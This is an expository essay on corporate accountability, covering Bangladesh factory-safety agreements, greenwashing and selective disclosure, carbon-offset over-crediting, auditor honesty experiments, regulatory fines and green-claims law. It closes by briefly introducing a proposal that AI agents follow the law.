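Several American retailers refused to join the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh because they objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. The Alliance also inspected factories, and over five and a half years it suspended 179 of them from all its members' supply chains. Factory owners therefore had good reason to fear either scheme. The main difference was that unions could enforce brands' commitments under the Accord but not under the Alliance, because no union had a contract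 with the Alliance's members.

Factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the Accord's first inspections by the time its original term ended in May 2018, and the Alliance reported 93 per cent when it closed that December. The higher figure does not show that the Alliance worked better, because the two rates come from different months and different sets of factories, and a scheme can raise its rate by suspending factories that refuse to make repairs. The most serious hazards can also remain when the rate is high. A factory may replace all its missing signs and still have no sprinklers, and fewer than 200 Accord factories had completed every repair by mid-2018.

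### What happened to workers' conditions, pay and jobs

The best evidence that buyers can improve safety comes from an experiment within the Alliance. In 2013 Bangladesh began to require factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but it hardly enforced the rule. For *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (2023), Boudreau worked with the Alliance to choose at random which of 84 factories it would press to comply first. At each of the 41 factories chosen, the Alliance trained committee members for two days, approved an action plan and monitored the committee closely for six months. Factories that repeatedly failed to show progress risked suspension.

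After three to four months, these factories had made small gains over the other 43. Their compliance with the committee law was 0.20 standard deviations higher, and their score for physical safety and safety awareness was 0.15 standard deviations higher. The share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15 to 16 per cent at the factories that kept usable logs. Official injury registers showed slightly more minor injuries, perhaps because workers had become more willing to report them. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity.

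Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. By the last visit, after the close monitoring had ended, the committees were still more active than those in the comparison group, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The Alliance paid for part of the study but had no right to review or block it. Boudreau, who works at Columbia Business School, regards enforcement by buyers as a stopgap until the government can do the job itself, according to the school.

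Bossavie and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about the whole response to the disaster. They used national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other Bangladeshi industries whose workers had followed similar trends before the collapse. Garment workers' conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But women's hourly wages, which were 20 per cent above the expected level in late 2013, were 20 to 25 per cent below it by 2016. Men's wages ended up close to the expected level.

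Factories that had to spend more on conditions may have recovered the money from women, who had fewer other jobs to go to. Longer hours may also have contributed. By 2016 women were working 3.4 hours a week more than expected, some of them possibly unpaid. If a woman's weekly pay stayed the same while her hours rose from 50 to 53.4, her hourly wage would fall by only 6 per cent, so overtime can't explain most of the drop. The measure of conditions covers sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and everyday dangers, but not the strength of the building, which the Accord had set out to improve.

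Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, applied the same method to countries instead of industries. They estimate that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 per cent fewer garment workers by 2017. Powell explains in an article for the Independent Institute that safety improvements raise the cost of employing Bangladeshis, which should shift business to other countries.

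The estimate compares actual employment with the growth that Grier and colleagues would have expected, so it does not mean that more than a quarter of workers lost their jobs. If the industry employed 4 million people in 2017, the estimate implies that it would otherwise have employed about 5.6 million. Bossavie and colleagues found no lasting fall in garment employment, and both findings can be true if the industry grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

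The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Bangladesh's manufacturers' association reported a round 4 million workers for several years in a row, and an estimate based on that figure would show a growing shortfall even if factories were hiring. The number of registered factories fell sharply after the collapse, but some of those no longer registered were unsafe ones that the reforms were meant to close, and larger factories may have taken over their orders and workers.

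The three studies also measure different things. Boudreau tested the effect of one extra requirement at factories the Alliance already supervised. Meeting it cost little compared with rewiring or strengthening a building, so the absence of job losses there is weak evidence of how major repairs affect employment. Bossavie and colleagues estimated the combined effect of everything that affected garment workers after the collapse, including a 77 per cent rise in the industry's minimum wage in December 2013. Grier and colleagues' estimate could also include the effects of other differences between Bangladesh and the comparison countries, such as the political unrest of 2013 to 2015. Neither of these two broader studies can isolate the effect of the Accord.

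None of the three can measure the main benefit either, because a collapse that kills a thousand people is too rare to show up in a few years of data. Powell notes that Bangladesh has had no disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza since the agreements began.

### The Accord and supply-chain law in 2026

The Alliance has ended, but the Accord continues as the International Accord and has expanded to Pakistan. It has 300 member brands, which buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Brands and unions renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more. They also renewed the Pakistani programme from January 2026, but four brands that buy there, including Hugo Boss, indicated that they would not sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026).

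Unions have lost some influence in Bangladesh since a local body that includes factory owners took over the inspections. Sultan and colleagues point out that unions hold a third of the seats on its board, compared with half on the Accord's original committee. Unions can still seek enforcement of unresolved complaints through their contract with the brands.

Companies that never signed such a contract have been hard to hold responsible. Canadian courts rejected a $2 billion class action by Rana Plaza victims against the retailer Loblaw, whose Joe Fresh clothes were made in the building. Several European governments have tried to close this gap with due diligence laws, which require large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and address them. France passed one in 2017 and Germany in 2021. These laws can make a brand answerable in its home country for conditions that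 the supplier's country permits or fails to police.

The European Union adopted a directive on the same lines in 2024, then cut it back before it took effect. Under amendments finalised in February 2026, it will cover only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. Regulators will be able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The amendments removed an EU-wide rule on compensation, so victims' right to sue will depend on each country's law. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029, and many of the brands in the Accord are probably too small for the directive to cover them.

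## Greenwashing and promises that change little

Companies under pressure can change what they do or what they say about it. Outsiders can read a new policy in minutes, but they may need years and expert help to find out whether a factory pollutes less. Shoppers, investors and reporters therefore tend to judge companies by their policies and labels, which cost companies much less than new equipment.

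Symbolic compliance means adopting a policy, label or audit without changing the conduct it is meant to govern. Responsible Care seems to be an example in the case of pollution, since researchers found no sign that it made members' plants cleaner. Greenwashing is a broader term for making an environmental record look better than it is.

Suppose that an announcement would relieve the pressure on a company just as well as a real improvement. If the company considers only the cost, it will choose the announcement when

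A + eL < K

A is the cost of the announcement, e is the chance that outsiders discover that nothing has changed, L is what the company would then lose, and K is the cost of the improvement. For example, a company could spend $20 million on pollution equipment or $500,000 on a sustainability report. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of being exposed and losing $50 million, the report has an expected cost of $5.5 million, and the company will not buy the equipment. If the chance rises to 40 per cent, the expected cost is $20.5 million and the equipment is cheaper.

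### Misleading people without lying

A vague claim, such as calling a product "eco-friendly", is hard to disprove because nobody has said what would make it false. Distant targets are also hard to check. A chief executive who promises net-zero emissions by 2050 will probably have retired by then, and a successor can drop the promise. AI companies can likewise drop most of their safety promises.

Some companies separate their policies from their operations, which sociologists call decoupling. A clothing brand's head office might sincerely adopt a strict code for suppliers while the brand's buyers still earn bonuses for getting the lowest price.

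Selective disclosure means publishing accurate figures about minor harms and leaving out the serious ones. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured it at 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used estimates by Trucost, an environmental research company, of which pollutants each company produced and how much damage each pollutant did:

selective disclosure = share of pollutants and resources disclosed − share of total damage they account for

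In one example, a railway company publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81 per cent. That looks very open, but those 22 account for only 51 per cent of the damage the company does. Its score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective about what they disclosed, especially in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel think this is because heavy polluters expect scrutiny and fear being caught. The number of environmental groups in a country made no measurable difference to the average company, so critics may deter only the companies they are likely to investigate.

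The average score was slightly below zero, so companies typically disclosed a larger share of their damage than of their pollutants. A cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions, for example, discloses most of its damage with one figure. Selective disclosure was therefore a problem at some companies but not the norm.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business group, pledging to deliver value to employees, communities and other stakeholders as well as shareholders. The group had previously held that corporations exist mainly to serve shareholders.

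In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared the federal violations of 141 listed signers in 2018 and 2020 with those of other listed companies, weighted to match the signers in size, profitability and other characteristics. Signers were 21 percentage points more likely to have broken at least one federal rule in a given year. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones, and none of these gaps narrowed after the companies signed.

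A company with more workplaces has more chances to break a rule, but matching companies by number of employees gave similar results. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but averaging two years on each side of the statement did not change the conclusion either. Violations show only whether a company meets the legal minimum. Carbon emissions are a better test of lawful harm, and signers' emissions were no lower than those of their peers and sometimes higher.

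Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They argue that signing is riskier for chief executives who don't mean it, because they are more likely to act against the statement and be publicly shamed for it. Investors should therefore be able to infer something from the signatures about who is sincere. They found that companies whose chief executives signed had higher ESG scores, later improved their scores for the treatment of employees and communities, and were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

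The disagreement is largely about ESG scores. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signers had higher scores, but they argue that the scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses, not how it behaves. If so, a company can improve its score by publishing more. The departures from Russia are better evidence because they cost companies money, but the difference between signers and non-signers was small, and leaving Russia was among the most visible things a company could do.

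Responding to a different critical paper, a Business Roundtable spokeswoman told Fortune (2021) that it was "deeply flawed" to think the statement required signers to adopt new bylaws, governance guidelines or corporate policies. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it leaves outsiders with no agreed way to tell whether a signer has kept its promise.

### Checking a carbon offset

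A company can claim lower emissions by buying carbon offsets. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Many come from projects that protect tropical forests. The number of credits depends on how much forest people would have cleared without the project, which nobody can observe.

Suppose a project's developer predicts that 1,000 hectares of forest will be lost without protection, and only 200 are. The project receives credits for saving 800 hectares. But if similar unprotected forest nearby lost only 250 hectares for every 1,000 predicted, the project probably saved about 50, and the credits for the other 750 or so result from the overestimate.

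West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, made this kind of comparison for projects in six countries. As in the studies of Bangladesh's garment industry, they used synthetic controls, building one for each project site from unprotected areas that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. They found evidence of reduced deforestation at only six of the 26 sites they could evaluate.

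Eighteen of the projects had published enough data for the researchers to recalculate their credits. The developers had predicted that these projects could generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. Using the comparison areas, the researchers found that only 5.5 million, or 6.2 per cent, were justified. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions, nearly three times the number justified. At that rate, an airline that bought 100,000 credits to offset 100,000 tonnes of emissions would have offset about 6,200 tonnes.

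Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that the sample was small, since 93 such projects were registered, and that the methods were unreliable. Verra runs the scheme that certified the projects, so it has an interest in the answer, but finding a good match for a particular forest is difficult. Later research provides more support for the projects than for the credits. Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* describes a study of 66 project units in 12 countries, and according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*, 19 per cent of the projects achieved what they had reported.

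A synthesis of evaluations of 44 forest carbon-credit projects found that most had slowed deforestation, but that together they had claimed more than ten times the effect that independent estimates supported. Co-author Julia Jones says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". A company that bought these credits may therefore have helped to protect a forest while making a false claim about its own emissions.

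### Auditors whom the plant does not pay

Inflated claims often get past an inspector because the company being inspected pays for the inspection, as in Responsible Care and forest certification. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested what happens when the company doesn't pay.

Many heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably making up their figures. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants:

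1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice what other plants reported paying.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

At the plants that stayed in the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, but independent engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants were just under the limit, when only 19 per cent were.

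Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses for accuracy began.

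The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the few most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the plants. Lawful pollution would not carry such penalties, so honest audits would reduce it only if customers, lenders or neighbours acted on the results.

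American power plants also made real changes when the demand had legal force. Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng (2024), in *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector*, compared plants that the Environmental Protection Agency had cited for a violation with nearby plants without one, using data from 2001 to 2020. The violators' emissions of carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides fell, in total and per unit of electricity. These plants burned less coal, used cleaner fuel and installed better pollution controls. A company that wanted only to look better would have had little reason to pay for these changes.

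The violators also generated less electricity. If nearby plants made up the shortfall, those plants' emissions would have risen, and the comparison would overstate the benefit. Customers seem to have paid much of the cost. The companies' production costs rose by an average of $139 million and their revenue by $161 million, partly because they charged more for electricity. Their profits did not change significantly.

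### When a promise binds the company that made it

Even an insincere promise can help critics, because they can show that the company has not met its own standard without having to persuade anyone that the standard is right. Rio Tinto's board, for example, had to judge the destruction at Juukan Gorge by the company's own published standards as well as the law.

In the 1990s Nike answered its critics with press releases and letters about conditions at its suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued the company for false advertising in 1998, arguing that many of these statements were untrue. Nike replied that the constitutional right to free speech protected the statements because they were part of a public debate. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that they were commercial speech, so the state's laws against false advertising applied. The US Supreme Court agreed to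 hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue.

Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which went to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether the statements were false. The lawsuit showed that a company can be sued over how it describes working conditions, even if the conditions themselves are lawful, but the payment was tiny for a company of Nike's size. Kasky could sue only because Nike had made factual claims about pay and safety, and a general commitment to all stakeholders would have given him very little to disprove.

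In a more recent French case, a Paris court found in October 2025 that the oil company TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 while it was still expanding oil and gas production. The court ordered the company to remove the claims from its website but not to produce less oil, because the case was about advertising. Google's weapons pledge suggests that a company can also escape a promise by openly withdrawing it, if it is willing to accept the criticism.

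### Companies that stop talking

The lawsuit also made Nike more secretive for about three years. It decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002, and did not issue another until 2005. The 2005 report came with the names and addresses of more than 700 supplier factories, which Nike had long resisted publishing.

Some companies keep quiet about their environmental efforts, which some people call "greenhushing". This is reasonable if critics punish companies for incomplete efforts and ignore those that say nothing. A company that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 40 per cent may face accusations of hypocrisy, while a rival that promised and achieved nothing stays out of the news. Marquis and Toffel's measure of selective disclosure also gives a company that discloses nothing a score of zero, the same as one that discloses everything.

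In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to support environmental claims with adequate evidence. Within days, Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers that had advertised its plans to reach net zero, removed almost everything from its website. The removal was a loss only if the claims were true. In November 2025 the Canadian government proposed removing parts of the law, partly because it believed some companies were slowing their environmental efforts in response to it.

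Carbon offsets raise the same concern. Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that Jones and another scientist, Simon Lewis, warned that companies might stop buying credits for fear of greenwashing accusations, leaving less money for forests. Companies' silence is hard to measure because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped its work or only stopped talking about it.

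### The law on green claims in 2026

The European Union has the strictest rules of the three largest Western jurisdictions. Since 27 September 2026, companies selling to EU consumers have not been allowed to describe a product in general terms as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They can't call a product carbon neutral on the basis of offsets, or use a sustainability label unless it is based on a certification scheme or established by a public authority. Companies that advertise a future environmental target must publish a detailed, realistic plan and have an independent expert regularly check their progress.

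These rules deal with vague claims and distant targets. A second proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required independent checks before a company could use an environmental claim. Negotiations stalled in June 2025, when the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

Britain relies more on general consumer law. In its Green Claims Code, published in 2021, the Competition and Markets Authority tells companies not to leave out important information and to consider a product's whole life, from manufacture to disposal. The authority used to need a court order to enforce the law behind the code, but since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company has misled consumers and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Financial Conduct Authority has a separate rule, in force since May 2024, that requires the firms it regulates to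 make only fair and clear sustainability claims.

The United States has no comparable federal law on green claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and its Green Guides explain how it interprets the law, but the guides are not binding and date from 2012. A review that began in December 2022 had not produced a new version by the end of 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on climate disclosure in 2024 but stopped defending it in court a year later. Since 2024, however, California has required companies that operate there to publish their evidence if they claim to be carbon neutral or to have significantly reduced their emissions. Companies that fail to do so face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $500,000.

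## When reputational pressure fails and what law adds

Rules on green claims make it easier to judge what a company says about itself. But accurate information restrains a company only if people can act on it and the company has something to lose. A reputational sanction is likely to work when:

- people can see the harm;
- they can trace it to one company;
- most of them agree that it is wrong;
- someone who deals with the company can go elsewhere;
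- the company has a name worth protecting;
- it can't escape a bad record by changing that name.

If one of these is missing, a company's expected loss from a public reaction can fall close to zero. Some harms stay hidden for decades. The company DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a West Virginia plant, and in 1984 it found PFOA in local tap water. No federal rule limited PFOA in drinking water, and DuPont did not tell residents. They found out only after a farmer whose cattle were dying sued the company in 1999 and the farmer's lawyer obtained its internal documents.

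Harm can also be obvious without anyone knowing whom to blame. Thousands of factories and vehicles pollute a city's air, and nobody can tell whose emissions caused a particular asthma attack. When people disagree about the conduct, as they did over Goya, a boycott may attract as many customers as it drives away. Customers often stay when the victims are strangers, which may be why polluters' market value fell by no more than their legal costs.

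### Companies without a consumer brand

Many companies sell only to other companies, so most people have never heard of them. Campaigners can sometimes reach them through a well-known customer, as they reached timber companies through Home Depot. Greenpeace accused Asia Pulp & Paper, a large Indonesian producer, of destroying rainforest. In 2011 Greenpeace campaigned against Mattel, claiming that the packaging for its Barbie dolls contained the producer's fibre. Within months, Mattel told its suppliers to avoid companies linked to deforestation. In 2013, after losing other customers too, Asia Pulp & Paper promised to stop clearing natural forest.

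Consumer pressure works only if the product reaches a company that shoppers recognise. Drivers do not know who supplied the gravel under a road, and the contractor who bought it probably cares more about price.

A company can also depend on a few suppliers that would rather avoid trouble. The British company Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other businesses. Its work was lawful, and regulators required animal tests for many new medicines. From 1999 activists pressured its banks, insurers and investors through peaceful protest, but also through threats and vandalism. By 2001 no commercial bank would serve the company, and the Bank of England had to give it an account.

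### Companies with no rival

English households can't choose their water company. Permits allow these companies to release untreated sewage into rivers and the sea during heavy rain, so that it doesn't back up into homes. In 2024 monitors recorded about 450,000 such spills, lasting a total of 3.6 million hours. Some violated the permits, but many were legal.

The public can see these spills, overwhelmingly dislikes them and knows which company is responsible, but even angry households have to pay their water bills. A water company's income does not depend on public trust, so it has little of the extra profit that keeps companies honest in Klein and Leffler's model.

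People therefore complained to politicians instead, and their anger changed the law and how it was enforced. In 2025 Parliament gave the regulator, Ofwat, power to ban bonuses for water company executives, and Ofwat fined Thames Water, the largest company, £122.7 million, mostly over its handling of sewage.

### Changing the name

A company can abandon a bad name and start again under a new one, which is often cheap and usually legal. *Names and Reputations* (McDevitt, 2011) found that residential plumbing firms whose record of complaints was one standard deviation worse than average were 133 per cent more likely to change their names than firms with an average record. If 3 per cent of firms with an average record changed their names, for example, about 7 per cent of those with the worse record would.

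Firms with a longer track record were less likely to change their names or close. Firms that had invested more in things like advertising were more likely to change their names than to close. Firms also valued their reputations more in small markets, perhaps because customers there are more likely to know each other and to notice that a new firm has the same plumber.

Some firms may not need to change their name to escape a bad reputation, because their customers never check it. McDevitt (2014), in *"A" Business by Any Other Name*, found that plumbing firms whose names began with an A or a number received five times as many complaints as others, on average, and charged more. Such names come first in an alphabetical directory, and someone with a serious leak may call the first firm listed. In an earlier draft, McDevitt also found that firms using several names received more complaints.

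A large company has more trouble hiding its past, because reporters remember it. But it can still make that past less obvious to customers by changing its name. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in Florida in 1996, the airline's parent bought a smaller carrier, AirTran, and adopted its name.

The law can pursue the people behind a business even when its name changes. A complaint on the website of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleges that an Illinois home-repair company traded under several names that it had not properly registered. The Ohio Attorney General sued a contractor who had allegedly used three trade names, and warned that "changing the name of your business doesn't mean you get a clean slate". Customers can't easily find out who owns a company, but a court can order the company to disclose its owner and can hold that owner responsible.

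### Vogel's argument that virtue has to pay

The political scientist David Vogel drew a general conclusion from limits like these in *The Revival of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2005), the first chapter of *The Market for Virtue*. Vogel argues that companies will keep doing more than the law requires only if it makes business sense. It does for companies that use their good conduct to attract customers, staff or investors, and for famous global companies that activists have singled out, but most companies are in neither group.

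Vogel thinks that improvement at some companies doesn't mean others will follow, because responsible companies and their less responsible competitors can both do well. Even companies that benefit from good conduct will usually spend only modest amounts on it. Unlike a government, the market can't force a company to do something that benefits society but loses money.

Vogel accepts that some managers have sincere social aims and that pressure has led companies such as Nike and Home Depot to make real changes. He found that more responsible companies were no less profitable than others, but not necessarily more profitable.

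The strongest reply is that campaigners can change which practices are profitable. Clearing forest was profitable for Asia Pulp & Paper until its customers began to leave. Penn State quotes Ruohao Zhang, an economist who has studied voluntary pollution programmes, as saying that public pressure may be enough to stop companies from free riding in them. Managers also have some freedom to give up profit, as Elhauge argued. The alternative to voluntary action is often a law that nobody enforces, such as Indonesia's minimum wage in the early 1990s.

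Vogel accepts much of this, acknowledging that pressure has often changed the way companies pursue profit and that persuading a large company can be easier than passing a law. The disagreement is mainly about how many companies pressure can reach. The reply is convincing for companies that have a brand or sell to companies that do, but it does little to answer Vogel's point about the rest. Responsible Care also suggests that companies can keep free riding for years when outsiders can't tell one member from another.

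### How law and pressure compare

| | Law | Non-legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every company under the rule, if someone enforces it | Mainly companies that people have heard of |
| Speed | Often years | Sometimes weeks |
| Proportion | Penalties follow rules but can be too small for large companies | Losses depend heavily on publicity |
| Fairness to the accused | A right to see the evidence, reply and appeal | No hearing and no appeal |
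| Third parties | Courts can order compensation and clean-up | Victims usually receive nothing |
| Durability | Lasts until repeal, though enforcement can weaken | Can fade when attention moves on |

Public pressure can work quickly partly because campaigners don't have to prove their claims first. In 1995 Shell had the British government's permission to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April, drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations in Germany and elsewhere, and on 20 June Shell gave up the plan. Greenpeace had claimed the buoy might contain 5,500 tonnes of oil, but in September it admitted that its measurements were wrong and apologised.

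Greenpeace maintained that its case against dumping at sea had never depended on the figure. But a court would have given Shell a chance to challenge the figure before ruling. Vogel says Shell's decision to dispose of the buoy on land may have increased the risk to the environment. The dispute also led to a lasting ban on dumping most disused oil platforms, which the countries around the north-east Atlantic agreed to in 1998.

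Legal reform can take longer than a company's response to public pressure, and it may not last. Rio Tinto announced its executives' departures less than four months after the blast at Juukan Gorge, but Western Australia's new heritage act did not take full effect until July 2023. Five weeks later, after protests from farmers and other landowners, the government announced that it would repeal the act. The state went back to the 1972 act with some amendments. One requires companies to report important new information about a site and lets the minister reconsider a consent, which the law did not allow in 2020.

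Voluntary climate commitments have also proved fragile. The *Climate Attitudes Survey Report* (2026) from C2ES, an American climate policy group, describes companies as facing pressure to abandon ambitious targets and stay quiet. Yet three-quarters of the 2,000 registered voters it surveyed thought companies had a responsibility to limit their effect on the climate. Majority support does not protect a commitment if its opponents push harder. Governments are not necessarily more reliable. *Corporate Climate Commitments* (Acharya, Engle and Wang, 2025) points out that they have struggled to make long-run climate policy credible, partly because of political uncertainty.

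### What one fine does

Some of the best evidence on what a credible legal penalty adds comes from the American paper industry. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The records contained 423 violations of two common limits on water pollution but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000, a small sum for a large mill.

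Each of these fines nevertheless cut the chance of a violation across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. The statewide reduction shrank to about 27 per cent in the second year. About 2 per cent of mills were in violation in a typical month, so a state with ten mills would expect between two and three monthly violations a year, and a fine would reduce that to less than one.

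Shimshack and Ward attribute the spread to the regulator's reputation. Managers do not know how strict a regulator will be, so they learn from how it treats their neighbours. In the background section's inequality, one fine raises every manager's estimate of p, the chance of a legal penalty. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect.

The mills reported their own discharges, but managers do not seem to have responded to fines by hiding violations. After a fine, mills reported about the same rate of compliance whether or not an inspector was present. Managers may have feared bad publicity as well as the fine itself, and the researchers could not separate the two. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 24 fines.

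Fines may reduce lawful pollution too. The mills discharged on average only about 35 per cent of what their permits allowed, much like those in Gunningham and colleagues' smaller sample. In a 2008 follow-up, the same two researchers found that mills already below their limits often cut their discharges further after a regulator fined someone else. These mills may have been widening their margin of safety, which makes sense only if there is a limit.

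### Promises under inspection

Regulators can also influence whether companies keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

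This is consistent with the evidence on fines. A threat can stop a violation, but a company that promises to reform only because of a threat may do just enough to end it. Short adds in *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's summary of the research, that activists can also monitor companies.

Regulators may be tempted to relax once a company has made such a promise. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported their own violations, and that those companies improved on average. But the working paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean past records. Regulators who equally trust all companies that report their own violations will therefore stop watching some of those that most need oversight.

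### When voluntary action weakens support for law

A voluntary promise could do harm if it persuades people that a law is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this on American voters, environmental activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked people whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. Depending on the version, companies promised 30 or 70 per cent recycled content, and half or all of the industry took part.

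Even modest promises reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, especially when the whole industry joined. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which supporters of regulation won 68 per cent of the time if companies did nothing, 16 per cent if the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4 per cent if it made a strong one. An industry could therefore avoid most of the risk of a new law with a promise that costs it fairly little.

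Later experiments found much smaller effects on the public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, showed people real promises by Coca-Cola to reduce plastic waste and found no significant change in support for bottle deposit laws. Information about Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for restricting certain insecticides by about 3 points out of 100. The information made people think that companies were already solving the problem and that Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, beliefs that pushed support in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier experiment and found no effect in the full sample, but a fall of less than 2 points among participants who had taken in the information.

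Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that voluntary changes could increase support for a law, depending on people's politics. Together, these results make it unlikely that voluntary action greatly weakens support among ordinary voters. But the later experiments did not retest activists or officials, who have far more influence over whether a bill gets written, so an industry may not need to change public opinion if it can persuade a few dozen of them to wait.

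Companies and activists may also act with a possible law in mind. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a mathematical model in which a company facing an active regulator restrains itself to prevent regulation, and activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. The published version concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Law can also provide standards for voluntary action. Aldy, Toffel and Ong found that companies' climate targets often mirrored government goals, and that some companies based their internal carbon prices on existing carbon taxes.

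### When law restrains the pressure

Governments sometimes protect companies from their critics. After the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, Britain made it an offence in 2005 to commit or threaten crimes or certain other unlawful acts to make businesses stop dealing with animal research organisations. Courts later imprisoned several of the campaign's leaders for blackmail. These measures targeted intimidation, and peaceful protest remained legal.

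Other laws restrict peaceful pressure. Since 1947, US law has generally barred unions from picketing a neutral company to make it stop dealing with an employer they are fighting. This prevents unions from using much of the tactic that worked against Asia Pulp & Paper. Arkansas requires many companies that want state contracts either to promise not to boycott Israel or to accept lower payment. A newspaper challenged the law as a violation of free speech, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022. In 1982, the US Supreme Court had ruled that the Constitution protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi town.

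Lawsuits can also make criticism expensive. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organisations to pay more than $660 million to the pipeline company Energy Transfer for defamation and other wrongs connected with protests against the Dakota Access pipeline. The judge reduced the award to about $345 million that October. Companies need some protection from false accusations, as the Brent Spar dispute showed, but a campaign group that could lose everything over one disputed statement may decide not to criticise a company. A state can also discourage restraint without forbidding it, as Mato Grosso did when it withdrew tax breaks from the soy traders.

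## Who answers publicly for what an AI agent does

Boycotts, bad press and resignations can restrain companies because they have customers, staff and a reputation to lose. An AI agent has none of these, so one prominent proposal for restraining agents relies on the law instead. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse illegal orders and should not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

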